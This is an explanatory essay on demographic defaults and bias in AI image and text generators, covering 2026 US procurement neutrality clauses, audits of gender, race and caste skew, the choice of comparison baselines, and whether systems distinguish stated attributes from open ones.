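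The General Services Administration (GSA), which handles much of the government's buying, spent most of 2026 on a contract clause to apply the principles. According to Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data Safeguarding Requirements*, the March draft asked contractors to make commercial efforts to comply with the principles, and the June draft required them to ensure compliance. In August, Will (2026) reported in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* that Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies that objected to the June draft.

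The final version is milder. Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, found that the phrase "unbiased AI principles" had mostly disappeared, along with the ban on embedding partisan or ideological judgments. Contractors must now make "reasonable efforts" to build models that give factual answers. The government can still test a model for bias and "unsolicited ideological content", and can suspend its use at any time. The word "unsolicited" directs the tests at what a model adds rather than what a user asked for. Contractors must also report any change that materially increases bias in a model's output within seven days.

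That clause took effect on 19 October 2026 as an interim policy. In its alert *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, the law firm Wiley expects a formal rulemaking to follow. The order and the budget office's guidance remain in force alongside the clause. On 20 October, the Pentagon's head of contracting policy, John Tenaglia, told buyers in a memo that compliance with both the order and the guidance was mandatory. The memo came with templates that buyers can adapt to the risk of each purchase, according to Harper (2026) in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*. A company that sells to both the GSA and the Pentagon may therefore sign two rather different promises about neutrality.

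### Is an uncorrected default neutral?

All of these rules treat a developer's deliberate adjustment as the main threat to neutrality. Hickok replies that bias already exists in the data and design of every AI system, that the choice of sources directly affects the output, and that the most common views in the data get amplified. Platformer similarly wrote about Gemini that companies rewrite prompts to make up for training data that reflects the biases of the culture it came from. On this view, the correction is a response to an earlier intervention.

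*DALL·E 2 Pre-Training Mitigations* (2022) describes how OpenAI unintentionally reduced the share of women in the model's training data by filtering out sexual and violent pictures. The filter removed more pictures of women than of men, probably because more of the women appeared in sexualised images. The word "woman" became 14% less frequent in the captions, compared with 6% for "man", and the model trained on the filtered data produced fewer images of women. OpenAI then gave the remaining pictures different weights to undo the effect. A strict rule against demographic adjustment would have prohibited this reweighting but not the filter that made it necessary.

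Developers also choose how closely a generator follows the prompt, which many image models control with a setting called guidance. Raising it produces pictures that match the words better but vary less, so pictures of "a doctor" drift towards what the model most strongly associates with doctors. This can exaggerate an imbalance as well as reflect it. In the extreme case, a model that always drew the most likely person would show a profession that is 60% male as entirely male. The setting has no natural value, and a developer who chooses one for the sharpness of the pictures also affects the mix of people in them.

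The critics reasonably answer that affecting the mix is different from aiming for a particular mix. A company could choose its data, filters and settings without looking at race or gender, much as an examiner marks papers without seeing the names. This would be neutral in the sense that no opinion about race or gender went into the product. However, a company that never looked would not have noticed what the filter had done. Once it looks, it has to decide whether to leave the effect in place, and it can no longer say that it has no view.

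### Who does the extra work

Telling users to specify what they want also puts the work on particular people. If a generator nearly always draws men, someone who wants a male doctor can type "a doctor", while someone who wants a woman has to notice the problem and add a word. The extra effort is small, but it recurs with every picture, and the added word doesn't always help. Luu found that some large companies' models produced East Asian faces even when he asked for Southeast Asian ones. He has had similar trouble with older software and with people. At three of six companies where he worked, someone changed his name in the records to Daniel from Dan, which is his legal name and is Vietnamese.

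An average can hide how unevenly a default disappoints different users. Suppose that 70% of users who ask for a doctor have a man in mind and 30% have a woman in mind. If the model draws men 90% of the time, it disappoints 34% of users overall, while an equal split disappoints 50%. The skewed default looks better on average, but it disappoints 90% of the users who wanted a woman, compared with 10% of those who wanted a man. Always drawing a man would give the lowest average, 30%, but would disappoint everyone who wanted a woman.

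Critics can point out that correction also creates work for users. Popular AI describes a developer who asked DALL·E 3 for a child called Kate making pizza with friends. The rewritten prompt made the children Caucasian, Hispanic, South Asian, Black and Middle Eastern, and the developer wanted to know how to leave their ethnicity out. Another user was drawing storyboards, and a character's ethnicity changed from one picture to the next. In 2025 a user of Adobe's Firefly complained of unwanted demographic mixtures in historical illustrations despite explicit instructions. These are individual complaints and don't show how common such problems are. The Firefly case is also overcorrection, if the report is accurate. But the storyboard problem could happen to anyone whose generator varies people by default, including users who don't object to variety.

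### Disclosure and settings

Critics who accept that no default is neutral can still object to companies choosing one in secret. During the Gemini affair, John Carmack, the programmer behind the video game Doom, wrote that the instructions and filters companies use to steer their models "should be public", and that he suspected many of their creators were ashamed of them. OpenAI's Laurentia Romaniuk similarly told Fox News in 2025 that people "should be allowed to know what goes into the way these models respond". OpenAI's programming interface now gives developers the revised version of an image prompt, which most people who use an app can't see.

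Disclosing Gemini's instructions would have spared its users a lot of guessing. Disclosure does less about skewed defaults, because there may be no instruction to disclose, and few of the people who type "a doctor" would see a published table of who the model draws.

A setting gives users more control than a notice. In *The Gemini Incident Continues* (2024), Mowshowitz observes that Google justified the mix of people in its images by pointing to its worldwide users, although Gemini knew his location and could have used it. A reader commenting on the article proposes a checkbox that would generate people based on where the user lives. A checkbox is less intrusive than a system that guesses, since users can see what it does and turn it off. But it has to start either ticked or unticked, and most people leave settings as they find them. The company could make everyone choose before generating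 their first picture, though few people have a ready opinion on what share of the doctors in their pictures should be women.

### Correcting towards what?

A developer that corrects its defaults needs a target, and the companies haven't agreed on one. OpenAI has tried to match the world's population and, for a while, gave each ancestry equal probability, while Google's target was its own users. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethicist who used to co-lead Google's ethical AI team, proposed starting from what the user intends. In Mowshowitz's summary, her system would follow any historical or present-day setting the user specified, and otherwise show a "dream world", a version of the present as people might wish it to be. He finds the system eminently reasonable, but thinks agreeing on whose dream world to show would be a large problem.

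This objection is strong against anyone who claims to know the right share of women doctors. It's weaker against modest corrections, because people who disagree about the right share can still agree that the current one is too low. If a model draws men 99 times in 100, it would have to draw more women to match an equal split, the national workforce or the world's doctors. A developer can raise the share of women until it reaches the lowest of these targets. This doesn't work when some targets are above the current share and others are below it. If 80% of a country's nurses are women and the model draws women 70% of the time, matching the workforce means drawing more women and an equal split means drawing fewer. The developer then has to choose a target or leave the default alone.

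### If defaults are more skewed than the world

The argument from statistics depends on how defaults compare with reality. If the share of women among the doctors that models draw is lower than the real share, anyone who wants pictures to match the world should want developers to correct the default. The argument would then count only against developers who raise the share of women above the real one.

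The argument from training data could still hold if a model were found to be more skewed than the world, because the model might still match its data. But the argument would be much less appealing, because its defenders could no longer say that the model shows the world as it is. They would have to explain why captioned web pictures should be the standard, and the best explanation is that using them keeps the company's opinions out. If the model also exaggerated the skew in its data, it would need correcting even by this standard.

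Someone can accept that a model draws too few women and still object to companies making political choices, because they think a developer has no right to decide silently how many women there should be. But the developer can't avoid having some default, so this objection better supports telling users about the mix and letting them change it than leaving the mix as it is. A company could correct its defaults, publish the rule it uses and offer a switch to turn the correction off. Trump's order may permit this, if the published rule and visible switch make the company's judgment "readily accessible to the end user".

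## How skewed defaults are, and compared with what

Image generators' defaults mostly don't match the world. Audits usually find a larger share of men in the images than in the workforce, especially for occupations where men and women are roughly balanced. Text models are skewed too, but often in other directions, and sometimes towards women. The size of the skew, and occasionally whether there is one, depends on the baseline used for comparison.

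### What image generators draw

Image models from different companies can default to different genders when given minimal prompts. In *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, Balestrio (2026) ran four such prompts 400 times each through Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image and OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5, as they stood in late January 2026. Google's model drew women 94% of the time, while OpenAI's drew men 71% of the time. The pooled figure of 62% women is far from either model's result.

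| Prompt | Men, GPT Image 1.5 | Men, Gemini 2.5 Flash Image |
|---|---|---|
| "a human being" | 99.2% | 13.5% |
| "an individual" | 92.0% | 10.2% |
| "a person" | 63.7% | 1.0% |
| "someone" | 27.5% | 0.5% |

The measured gender skew of OpenAI's model depends on the wording of the prompt, even among these prompts, which most users would treat as interchangeable. Auditors who used only "someone" would have concluded that the model favours women, and those who used only "a human being" that it hardly ever draws them.

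DeepFace, a program that guesses demographic traits from faces, labelled about 96% of the people generated by Google's model and 97% of those generated by OpenAI's as white. These figures are probably rough. When Balestrio measured skin colour directly, Google's people were noticeably darker than OpenAI's, and many had skin tones in the middle of a standard scale. Make-up may explain some of the difference, since the models often gave women blush. Still, DeepFace's "white" label seems to include people whom many viewers would describe differently.

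The prompts in *A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators* (Mucher, Pham and colleagues, 2026) did not specify a person's race but gave an occupation, home area or surname, for which the US census supplies a racial breakdown. US courts already use such proxies for race as indirect evidence of discrimination, for example when a lender turns down applicants from certain neighbourhoods. The researchers made 100 images for each of 150 prompts with each of three generators, and used a Google language model to classify the race of each person shown.

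Google's Imagen 4 Fast overrepresented white people more than the other two models, and its skin tones were lighter and more uniform. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo was furthest from the census overall but had the widest range of skin tones, so it would suit a developer who wanted variety more than one who wanted accuracy. Mucher and colleagues chose fast, cheap versions of each model, so Google's more capable generators may behave differently. They also decline to say what an unbiased generator would produce, because "there is no standard benchmark for reality".

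Some defaults concern traits that few users would think to specify. Alvero and colleagues tested 27 generators, including recent ones such as GPT Image 2 and Midjourney v8, with prompts that never mentioned looks. They had 550 US adults rate the looks of a sample of the generated faces and of real people in photographs. For all 23 generators with enough rated images, the generated faces scored higher than the real ones, by 0.34 to 2.06 points on a seven-point scale.

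The extra attractiveness was also unequal. Two automated measures gave white faces higher scores than Black ones in every generator. Because the measures might be biased towards white faces, the researchers also ran them on photographs. They found a gap there too, but it was roughly two to three times as large in generated faces. The prompts had named the race, so this evidence of exaggeration doesn't depend on anyone's view of how many people of each race should appear in generated images.

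### Leaving gender out

Finkley, Li and Walsh (2026), in *Neutrality Bites*, tested how often six language models leave a character's gender out of a story. They gave each model an opening such as "and then the bear said, 'I must go to the river'" and asked it to continue the story in up to three sentences. They varied the animal and the place, collected 23,800 stories, and counted the pronouns that referred to the animal.

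About 1,300 readers of The Pudding, a data journalism site, had earlier continued nearly the same story, always with the river as the setting. The fairest comparison therefore uses only the models' river stories.

| Who wrote the stories | "He" | "She" | "It", "they" or no pronoun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six models, all settings | 40.6% | 2.2% | 57.2% |
| Six models, river only | 31.6% | 2.8% | 65.6% |
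| People, river only | 39.8% | 13.4% | 46.7% |

The models used neutral language more often than people did, and most of the increase came from a drop in female characters. In the river stories, the share of male characters was about a fifth lower than in the human stories, and the share of female characters about four-fifths lower. Among animals with a gender, 92% were male in the models' stories and 75% in the human ones. Bears were female in 8 of the models' 3,400 bear stories.

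If gender-neutral characters are an attempt to correct bias, they improve one measure of it and worsen another. An audit that counted only male characters would show progress, but a parent looking for a story about a female bear would be less likely to find one from a model than from a human author, although human authors weren't balanced either. Finkley and colleagues recommend spreading genders more evenly across characters instead of avoiding gender.

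It isn't certain that developers introduced the neutrality as a correction. In UW News' *AI models nearly erase female characters when they write kids stories* (2026), Walsh calls this a hypothesis and notes that researchers can only test proprietary models from the outside. English speakers also often call animals "it", as in nearly half of the human stories. Models that avoided gender more often didn't consistently have more or fewer female characters. Olmo 3, an open model, avoided gender in 85% of its stories and had female characters in 3.2%. Mistral Medium avoided it in 72% and had female characters in 0.2%. OpenAI's newer model, GPT-5.1, was less neutral than GPT-4o and used "he" in 65% of its stories, compared with 40% for GPT-4o.

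The prompt also didn't mention children, so the results apply to openings of animal stories rather than finished children's books. Google's Gemini Storybook, which makes illustrated stories for parents to read aloud, might behave differently.

### One gender per occupation

Text models assign genders to people when the format requires one. *Generating the Modal Worker* (Van der Linden, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) asked four models for more than 1.5 million short profiles of workers in 41 occupations, each with a name, age, gender and ethnicity. Every prompt ended with "in the United States", so the US workforce is a less arbitrary baseline here than in most audits.

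The models mostly assigned one gender to each occupation. In the typical occupation, DeepSeek V3.1 and Mistral-medium gave every profile the same gender, while GPT-4 gave 99% of profiles the same gender and Gemini 2.5 gave 89%.

Sometimes the models overrepresented the gender that is in the minority. Women are 46% of US doctors, but three of the four models made most of their doctors women. Gemini made women 85% of its software developers and 78% of its engineers, although the real shares are 20% and 15%. Van der Linden and colleagues suspect that developers' attempts to reduce bias are responsible. If so, the correction to Gemini went well past an equal split and left these occupations about as skewed toward women as the real workforce is toward men.

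Whether the models produce too many women overall is less clear. A simple average across occupations gives slightly too many women, while a regression that pools all four models estimates that women's share in a typical occupation is about six points too low. The finding that each model sticks to one gender is more reliable because it doesn't depend on how the occupations are averaged.

On race, the text models erred in a different direction from the image generators. Relative to each group's share of the workforce, they underrepresented White people by 31 percentage points and Black people by 9, and overrepresented Hispanic people by 17 and Asian people by 12. Gemini came close to the real racial variety within most occupations, but it still made 99.9% of its housekeepers Hispanic. A company that tested only its image generator for racial skew could draw the wrong conclusion about its chatbot.

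### What OpenAI measured in 2025

Outside audits have to guess which prompts matter to users. In March 2025, OpenAI published its own measurements for DALL·E 3 and for the new generator built into GPT-4o, known as 4o image generation. It used one set of prompts for individuals, such as "a happy person" and "a doctor", and another for groups, such as "three construction workers". It ran each prompt 20 times, then calculated three kinds of figure:

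- the overall share of each gender, race and skin tone
- the share of prompts whose 20 results included more than one gender, race or skin tone
- the *Shannon entropy*, a measure of how evenly results are spread, which is 0 if they are all the same and 1 if every category is equally common

For individuals, the results were as follows.

| Measure | DALL·E 3 | 4o image generation |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 86% | 79% |
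| Prompts with mixed gender | 35% | 46% |
| Entropy for gender | 0.17 | 0.27 |
| White people | 90% | 67% |
| Prompts with mixed race | 52% | 85% |
| Entropy for race | 0.13 | 0.36 |

The new generator did better on every line, but the gender figures seem hard to reconcile. If every prompt gave a woman 21% of the time, the chance of getting 20 men in a row would be 0.79^20, or about 0.9%. About 99% of prompts should then have produced both genders, but OpenAI reported 46%.

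Entropy points the same way. If *p* is the share of men, the entropy for two genders is

H = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*).

For a split of 79% to 21%, that comes to 0.74. Samples of only 20 images would lower the expected figure to about 0.70, but OpenAI reported 0.27.

Both gaps probably arise because the skew varies widely between prompts. More than half of the prompts produced the same gender all 20 times. If OpenAI averaged the entropy over prompts, the remaining 46% must have averaged about 0.59, roughly the entropy of 17 images of one gender and 3 of the other. This is an inference from the tables, since OpenAI didn't publish results for individual prompts. It fits Balestrio's finding that a later OpenAI model produced 71% men on average, with a range from 27.5% to 99.2%.

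A developer who saw only the 79% might try to correct the default by raising the chance of drawing a woman for every prompt. That change would have no effect on any prompts that already produced women every time, as "a nurse" might, and it would be much too small for others. The share of mixed prompts is also an incomplete measure. A prompt that gives 19 men and one woman counts as mixed, so a developer could bring the share to 100% while the pictures stayed overwhelmingly male.

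Pictures of groups were much less skewed than pictures of one person. In 4o's group pictures, 56% of the people were men, every prompt produced both genders, and the entropy was 0.95. Having several people in each picture gives more chances for variety, but that can't explain the nearly even split. The model could evidently draw women in these settings, and the skew was mainly in pictures of one person. Race varied less by prompt than gender did. If every prompt had produced white people 67% of the time, nearly all prompts would have produced more than one race within 20 draws, and 85% did.

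OpenAI wrote that it would keep refining its approach and would use both the share of mixed prompts and entropy to track progress on gender. But its April 2026 card for ChatGPT Images 2.0 and its September card for ChatGPT Images 2.5 contain no figures on default representation. The company may still measure defaults internally, but outsiders can't tell from the cards whether the defaults have improved. Balestrio's results for GPT Image 1.5 don't show this either, because his prompts and method of classifying faces were different from OpenAI's.

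### Do image generators exaggerate real occupations?

A generator can draw too many men either by adding men to every occupation or by exaggerating existing imbalances, pushing each occupation further towards its majority gender. In a mostly female occupation, the first error produces too many men and the second produces too many women.

Early audits focused on whether image generators exaggerate real disparities. *Easily Accessible Text-to-Image Generation Amplifies Demographic Stereotypes at Large Scale* (2023), by Federico Bianchi and colleagues, found that Stable Diffusion exaggerated racial and gender disparities in US occupations. *Stable Bias* (2023), by Sasha Luccioni and colleagues, tested three generators on 146 professions. The images correlated with US labour statistics but consistently underrepresented marginalised groups.

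The best-known analysis of that period was Bloomberg's *Humans Are Biased. Generative AI Is Even Worse* (2023), for which Leonardo Nicoletti and Dina Bass used Stable Diffusion to make 300 images for each of 14 jobs. Women were 3% of the judges in the images, compared with 34% of real US judges. About 70% of the fast-food workers had darker skin, although about 70% of real US fast-food workers are white. The model exaggerated the real gender imbalance among judges, but it turned the white majority of fast-food workers into a minority.

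Later versions of Stable Diffusion behaved similarly. Gupta and Brown (2026), in *Newer Is Not Fairer*, made 8,000 images of 20 occupations with four versions of the model. Women's share of these occupations averages 50% in the US workforce, but it was 24% in the images. The shortfall grew from 27 percentage points in the oldest version to 31 in SDXL, the third version, then fell to 20 in Stable Diffusion 3 Medium.

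Much of that shortfall came from occupations in which most workers are women. In the United States, 82% of social workers are women, but two versions of the model drew women only 22% of the time. Women's share had less room to fall in the male-dominated occupations, where they were only about 20% of workers to begin with. Gupta and Brown also made 100 images with OpenAI's GPT-image-1 and report that 68.5% showed men, which is impossible with 100 images, so that comparison is best ignored.

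In *Automated Evaluation of Gender Bias Across 13 Large Multimodal Models*, Contreras (2025) tested commercial systems from eight companies in the summer of 2025. He used 75 prompts, split equally among occupations that people associate with men, with women and with neither.

| Type of occupation | Men in US workforce | Men in images |
|---|---|---|
| Associated with men | 81.1% | 93.0% |
| Associated with neither | 49.8% | 68.3% |
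| Associated with women | 17.0% | 22.5% |

The models drew a higher proportion of men than the workforce contains in all three groups of occupations, and the excess was largest in the balanced group. For the occupations associated with women, Contreras describes the images as having fewer men than the labour data, but his averages show slightly more, a difference small enough to be chance. So the models exaggerated the imbalance in male occupations but not in female ones, which looks more like a general skew towards men than a tendency to exaggerate existing imbalances.

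A single score can hide a skew towards men. Contreras measures how far each model's images are from 50% men, compares that with the workforce, and averages the results for male and female occupations. Imagen 4 Fast scored +0.6% against US figures. Men appeared in 88% of its images of male occupations, an imbalance 22% larger than the real one, and in 24% of its images of female occupations, an imbalance 21% smaller than the real one. Both errors added men, but they cancelled out in the average. Against global labour figures, the same images scored −2.0%, which changed the result from slightly exaggerating stereotypes to slightly reducing them.

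These results deserve some caution, partly because Contreras works for Aymara, which makes the testing software he used. He also used language models to find the labour statistics. Each image model generated only one picture per prompt, so its score for each group is based on about 25 images. The averages over all 13 models are therefore more reliable than the ranking.

Not every image generator draws a large excess of men. *The Digital Mirror* (2025) uses Finnish employment statistics to compare DALL·E 3 with another generator, Ideogram. In occupations where more than 90% of Finnish workers are women, DALL·E 3 drew women 47% of the time and Ideogram 98%. In balanced occupations, DALL·E 3 drew women 3% of the time and Ideogram 48%.

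These audits compare pictures with the workforce, not with the training data. Seshadri and colleagues found that most of Stable Diffusion's apparent exaggeration of the skew in its training data disappeared when they compared prompts with similar training captions. A model can therefore reproduce its data fairly faithfully and still misrepresent the workforce.

### One doctor, four baselines

Even the right workforce figure can be hard to find. Gupta and Brown compared their pictures of "a cleaner" with a workforce that is 46% female, but that figure combines janitors, who are about 29% women, with housekeeping cleaners, who are about 89% women. "Scientist" has a similar problem, since about 20% of physicists and 75% of psychologists are women. The models drew so few women that a different figure would not have changed the direction of the result, but the choice would matter for a model whose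 output was closer to the workforce figures.

Doctors are simpler to count, and they show how much the choice of baseline matters. OpenAI didn't publish separate figures for "a doctor", so the table uses 4o's figures for individuals in general (21% women and 67% white people) as a stand-in. It compares this assumed default with four baselines.

| Baseline | Women | White people | Verdict on the default |
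|---|---|---|---|
| US doctors | 46% | Just under two-thirds | Far too few women, white share about right |
| World population | About 50% | Under a quarter | Far too few women, far too white |
| Equal split | 50% | 14% | Far too few women, far too white |
| Doctors in the user's region, if that is Africa | 28% | Few | Slightly too few women, far too white |

The US figure for women is the one van der Linden and colleagues used, and the figure for race comes from the Association of American Medical Colleges. There is no worldwide census of race, but nearly 60% of people live in Asia and nearly 20% in Africa, so the white share would be under a quarter even if everyone living elsewhere were white. The equal split is across the seven racial categories in OpenAI's tables. The regional figure for women comes from *Gender Equity in the Health Workforce* (2019), in which Mathieu Boniol and colleagues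 at the World Health Organization analysed data from 104 countries.

The generator underrepresents women in every row of the table, by 7 to 29 percentage points. The rows would disagree only if it drew women more often. If it drew them half the time, it would match the equal split and the world population. It would be 4 points above women's share of doctors in the US, a gap too small to detect in a hundred images, and 22 points above their share in Africa. It would still be 3 points below their share in Europe, which is 53%.

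On race, a default that looks accurate for the United States has several times too many white people by any of the other standards. Even the US match is partly an accident, because two errors offset each other. In 4o's pictures, 19% of people were Black and 4% were East Asian or Indian, whereas about 6% of US doctors are Black and about a fifth are Asian. An audit that reported only the white share would miss both errors.

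The choice of baseline can also reverse the result for real models. Stable Diffusion 3 Medium drew women in 55% of its pictures of teachers, slightly more than an equal split but 19 points below the US figure of 74%. In Contreras's test, Amazon's Nova Canvas came closest to an equal split, with men in 64% of the pictures for male occupations and 37.5% for female ones, but these shares were 17 and 20 points away from those in the US workforce. Runway's Gen-4, which exaggerated stereotypes more than any other model by his measure, was only 15 and 13 points away. With so few images per model, the order could easily be due to chance, but this evidence doesn't support calling Nova Canvas the most accurate of the 13 models.

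The right baseline depends partly on the complaint. If the worry is that pictures mislead people about who works as a doctor, they should be compared with actual doctors, preferably where the viewer lives. If the worry is that girls see too few women doctors to imagine becoming one, matching the workforce isn't enough, because pictures of a profession with few women would still show few women. World population is the hardest baseline to defend for a single occupation, although OpenAI used it for DALL·E 2. It reflects neither the make-up of the world's doctors nor an equal chance for every group.

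OpenAI no longer names a target balance. In 2025 it wrote that its measurements don't imply a single correct balance, and that it eventually wants defaults that are "more localized to any one user's particular location". That would only partly help the doctor in Lagos who imagines someone like herself. If the generator matched the doctors in her region, nearly all the doctors it showed her would be African, but about 70% would be men.

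## Whether a system can tell a request from a gap in the prompt

Whichever baseline a developer chooses, a correction should apply only to attributes that the prompt leaves open. The system has to work out what the user stated and what the context implies before it corrects anything. Otherwise it may overcorrect by changing an attribute the prompt fixed, or leave the skewed default in place because it mistook an open attribute for a fixed one.

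### Prompts with one expected answer

DALL·E 3 scored 92% and 4o image generation scored 97% on OpenAI's March 2025 test of prompts with one expected answer, such as "the founding fathers" and "a stereotypical Indian person". OpenAI said 4o had saturated the test, so the test can show little further improvement.

An error rate of 3% is low for one picture but adds up over several. If errors were independent, a user who asked for four pictures would get at least one incorrect picture about 11% of the time, compared with 28% for DALL·E 3. Errors are probably concentrated in a few prompts that fail often, but OpenAI didn't publish results for individual prompts.

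A generator that never varied anybody's race would do well on the founding fathers and badly on "a doctor", so a high score on prompts with fixed attributes doesn't by itself show that a model can distinguish them from open ones. But 4o also produced more racial variety than DALL·E 3 on open prompts, so it seems to have improved at making the distinction.

The test measures whether a correction changed the person's race, but not whether the user got the requested stereotype, so it covers less than its second example suggests. A generator that ignored the word "stereotypical" and drew an Indian commuter in jeans would apparently pass.

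OpenAI also left out prompts that state an attribute. For those, its rule is to follow the user even when the request contradicts history. Suppose a school is staging *Hamilton*, the musical in which Black and Latino actors play the founders, and a teacher asks for a poster with a Black George Washington. Under the rule, the system makes the poster without having to guess whether the request is a mistake, a joke or a casting decision. The rule ranks what the user states first, what the context implies second and the default last. OpenAI didn't report how often 4o follows it. Neither its April 2026 card nor its September 2026 card for newer generators includes the ahistorical test, so the public doesn't know how the current generators would score.

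The founding fathers are also an easy case, because there are many paintings of them. In the participatory tests described in *Going PLACES* (2026), prompts from Punjab for the "chera dynasty" and the "pandiyan dynasty", which ruled parts of southern India, produced unrelated people, some of whom looked East Asian. That could happen without any diversity rule, because a model that has learned little about the Cheras has no basis for treating their appearance as fixed. Prompts for the cricketers Sachin Tendulkar and Virat Kohli produced generic people, although a rule against depicting real individuals could explain that. DALL·E 3 also scored much lower on the DoFaiR benchmark than on OpenAI's test, though the two score pictures differently.

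### Naming a group

The hardest prompts name a group without requesting a stereotype. "An Indian person" specifies the person's nationality but not their age, clothes or income. A correction triggered by missing demographic words won't help, because the prompt already includes a demographic word.

In *Marked Personas* (2023), Myra Cheng, Esin Durmus and Dan Jurafsky asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to describe imaginary people of a given race and gender, and compared the results with descriptions people had written from the same prompts. The models' descriptions contained more racial stereotypes. Many of the stereotypical words were complimentary, such as "strong" and "resilient" for Black women, so a filter for insults would have missed them.

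Current chatbots seem to have a similar bias about gender. *He's tinkering in his shed while she cries in the kitchen* (McKenna and Tshuma, 2026), an opinion article based on 112 story prompts to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Copilot, reports that the stories gave men plans and ambitions and women emotions and caregiving. Each story may be plausible on its own, so the pattern is as hard to notice as a run of male doctors.

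Naming a group in an image prompt can stereotype majorities too. According to Longreads, "American person" produced mostly light-skinned white women in front of an American flag in Rest of World's 2023 analysis. But the effect seems to be stronger for some countries than for others. In *Documenting Patterns of Exoticism of Marginalized Populations within Text-to-Image Generators*, Ghosh, Gautam and colleagues (2025) measured whether people's appearance changed with what they were doing. They made 25 Stable Diffusion images for each prompt, such as "Person from Libya getting groceries", and compared them with the same model's images of a person from Libya doing nothing in particular. A similarity score near 1 means the activity made little difference.

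The average score was 0.40 for the United States, Britain and Australia, and 0.74 for 13 countries including India, Egypt and Mexico. Britons wore aprons to cook and polo shirts to play golf. Papua New Guinea had the highest score, 0.88, and its people were shirtless with face paint whether they were cooking or getting groceries. Some Egyptians wore a pharaoh's headcloth on a plane, a setting that implies ordinary modern clothes, so the named nationality outweighed the context.

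The score measures how alike two pictures are, not how stereotyped they are, so a model that drew every Briton in the same grey suit would also score high. Ghosh and colleagues looked through the images to check that the similarity came from clothing. The figures are for Stable Diffusion, and the paper includes only a few DALL·E 3 pictures for comparison.

In commercial systems, automatic prompt revision often adds the stereotype before the image model gets the prompt. Urman and colleagues found that revision added "alps", "chalet", "chocolate" and "fondue" to prompts about Switzerland, and "desert", "thobe", "palm" and "islamic" to prompts about Saudi Arabia across every subject they tested. India was a partial exception because the image models produced bindis, dhotis and curry even from the original prompts, and the revision added marigolds, rangoli patterns and the Taj Mahal. Turning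 off the revision would therefore reduce stereotypes less for India than for Switzerland.

A prompt can also evoke a group without naming one. *SoS* (2026) examines how image models respond to the language a prompt is written in, as well as its meaning. That language can introduce national stereotypes. Someone who types "a doctor" in Hindi may only be using the language they speak. It's reasonable to guess that they would like an Indian doctor, but not that they want the doctor to look stereotypically Indian.

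### What a surname implies

Caste, the hereditary ranking of social groups in South Asia, is difficult for the same reason. *Interpretations, Representations, and Stereotypes of Caste within Text-to-Image Generators* (Ghosh, 2024) found that Stable Diffusion's default pictures of an "Indian person" resembled its pictures of high-caste people. Its pictures of Dalits, whom higher castes long treated as "untouchable", showed signs of poverty and prominently featured rural settings and protests.

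Those prompts named a caste, but many Indian surnames imply one. *How AI Models Reproduce Caste Bias* (2026), an audit of Grok, Gemini and Claude by the Center for the Study of Organized Hate, describes how responses about a successful entrepreneur differed when the surname changed. Gemini gave Sunita Kamble, whose surname is associated with Dalits, a sustainable packaging company that created opportunities for marginalised women. It gave Meena Sharma, who has an upper-caste surname, a venture-backed health-technology company and a place on several "30 Under 30" lists. The audit is small and gives no rates, so it can't show how often this happens.

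A system can defensibly treat Kamble's surname as implying her caste, just as mentioning the founding fathers implies their race. The prompt still leaves her line of business open. A system could judge the caste correctly but wrongly treat the business as implied too, and a test that checks only whether the character belongs to the expected group would score the story as a success.

Removing caste names and surnames that signal caste from prompts may not keep caste out of the images either. In *Beyond Categories of Caste*, Singh, Das and colleagues (2026) used Gemini 2.5 Flash to make 1,536 images of everyday scenes such as eating, studying and praying, using 16 names alone and in pairs. Some of the names had no surname or one that several castes share. Singh and colleagues argue that the images still expressed caste through who appeared respectable and in what surroundings. They relied on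 close reading, with one image for each combination of names and prompt, so others could disagree with particular interpretations. If they are right, searching prompts for sensitive words would miss much of the problem.

### When a request loses to the default

Even when a prompt states an attribute and leaves nothing to infer, the model may draw the opposite. In April 2024, Mia Sato of The Verge asked Meta's image generator dozens of times for an Asian person with a white friend or spouse, and got the requested combination only once. A year earlier, researchers writing in The Lancet had tried to get Midjourney to show a dark-skinned doctor treating a light-skinned child. According to AlgorithmWatch's *Some image generators produce more problematic stereotypes than others*, the tool "stubbornly refused" and produced colonial clichés.

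Results for newer models are mixed. Dai and colleagues wrote three prompts for each of 1,831 scenes, one that left an attribute open, one that asked for the stereotype and one that asked for its opposite. Qwen-Image produced 72% of the requested stereotypes and 48% of the requested opposites. The gap was widest in scenes where the model always drew the stereotype when the attribute was left open, partly because requests for the stereotype almost always succeeded in those scenes. Requests for the opposite succeeded about as often there as in scenes with a weaker default.

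Counter-stereotypical requests failed in different ways depending on how strong the stereotyped default was. In scenes with no stereotyped default, only 3% of the images for these requests showed the stereotype, and most failures showed neither attribute. In scenes with the strongest default, 31% showed the stereotype. For Stable Diffusion 3, which was not used to choose the scenes, the share rose from 4% to 48%. An image with neither attribute may only mean that the requested attribute is hard to draw, but an image with the stereotype suggests much more strongly that the default overrode the request.

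Dai and colleagues tested two leading commercial generators on the open prompts only. GPT Image 2 matched the prompt in 99.6% of its images but also had the highest average stereotype score of the four models tested. It seems to draw what a prompt contains accurately but add stereotyped details of its own. It would therefore probably draw "a woman mover" correctly more often than Qwen-Image does, though results from the open prompts can't confirm this. Google's Nano Banana 2 returned no image for 21% of requests, mainly for scenes about race, religion and profession, although none of those prompts asked for a stereotype.

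Image generators follow requests for even small details less reliably for some groups than for others. When Ghosh and colleagues asked Stable Diffusion for Americans in caps, it showed people wearing caps, but when they asked for Indigenous Americans in caps, it showed people wearing feathered headgear.

Text models can delete an attribute that the user stated. The Center for the Study of Organized Hate asked chatbots to polish professional biographies in which people described themselves as Dalit. Gemini cut the word from "a Dalit researcher" and changed a Dalit doctor into one who treats marginalised communities. Claude kept the word in one test and dropped it in another. Grok was the most likely to keep it, but in the same audit it gave a manual scavenger, someone who cleans out human waste by hand, a surname historically tied to Dalit sanitation workers. A model can be relatively good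 at keeping what users state and still have bad defaults, so developers need to test the two separately.

### "Typical", "realistic" and "authentic"

Some instructions are hard to classify even for a careful human reader. "A typical Indian person" could be a request for the stereotype, for someone close to the average, or just for an Indian person who isn't famous. The average Indian is under 30, and nearly half of Indians are female, so the first two readings lead to very different pictures.

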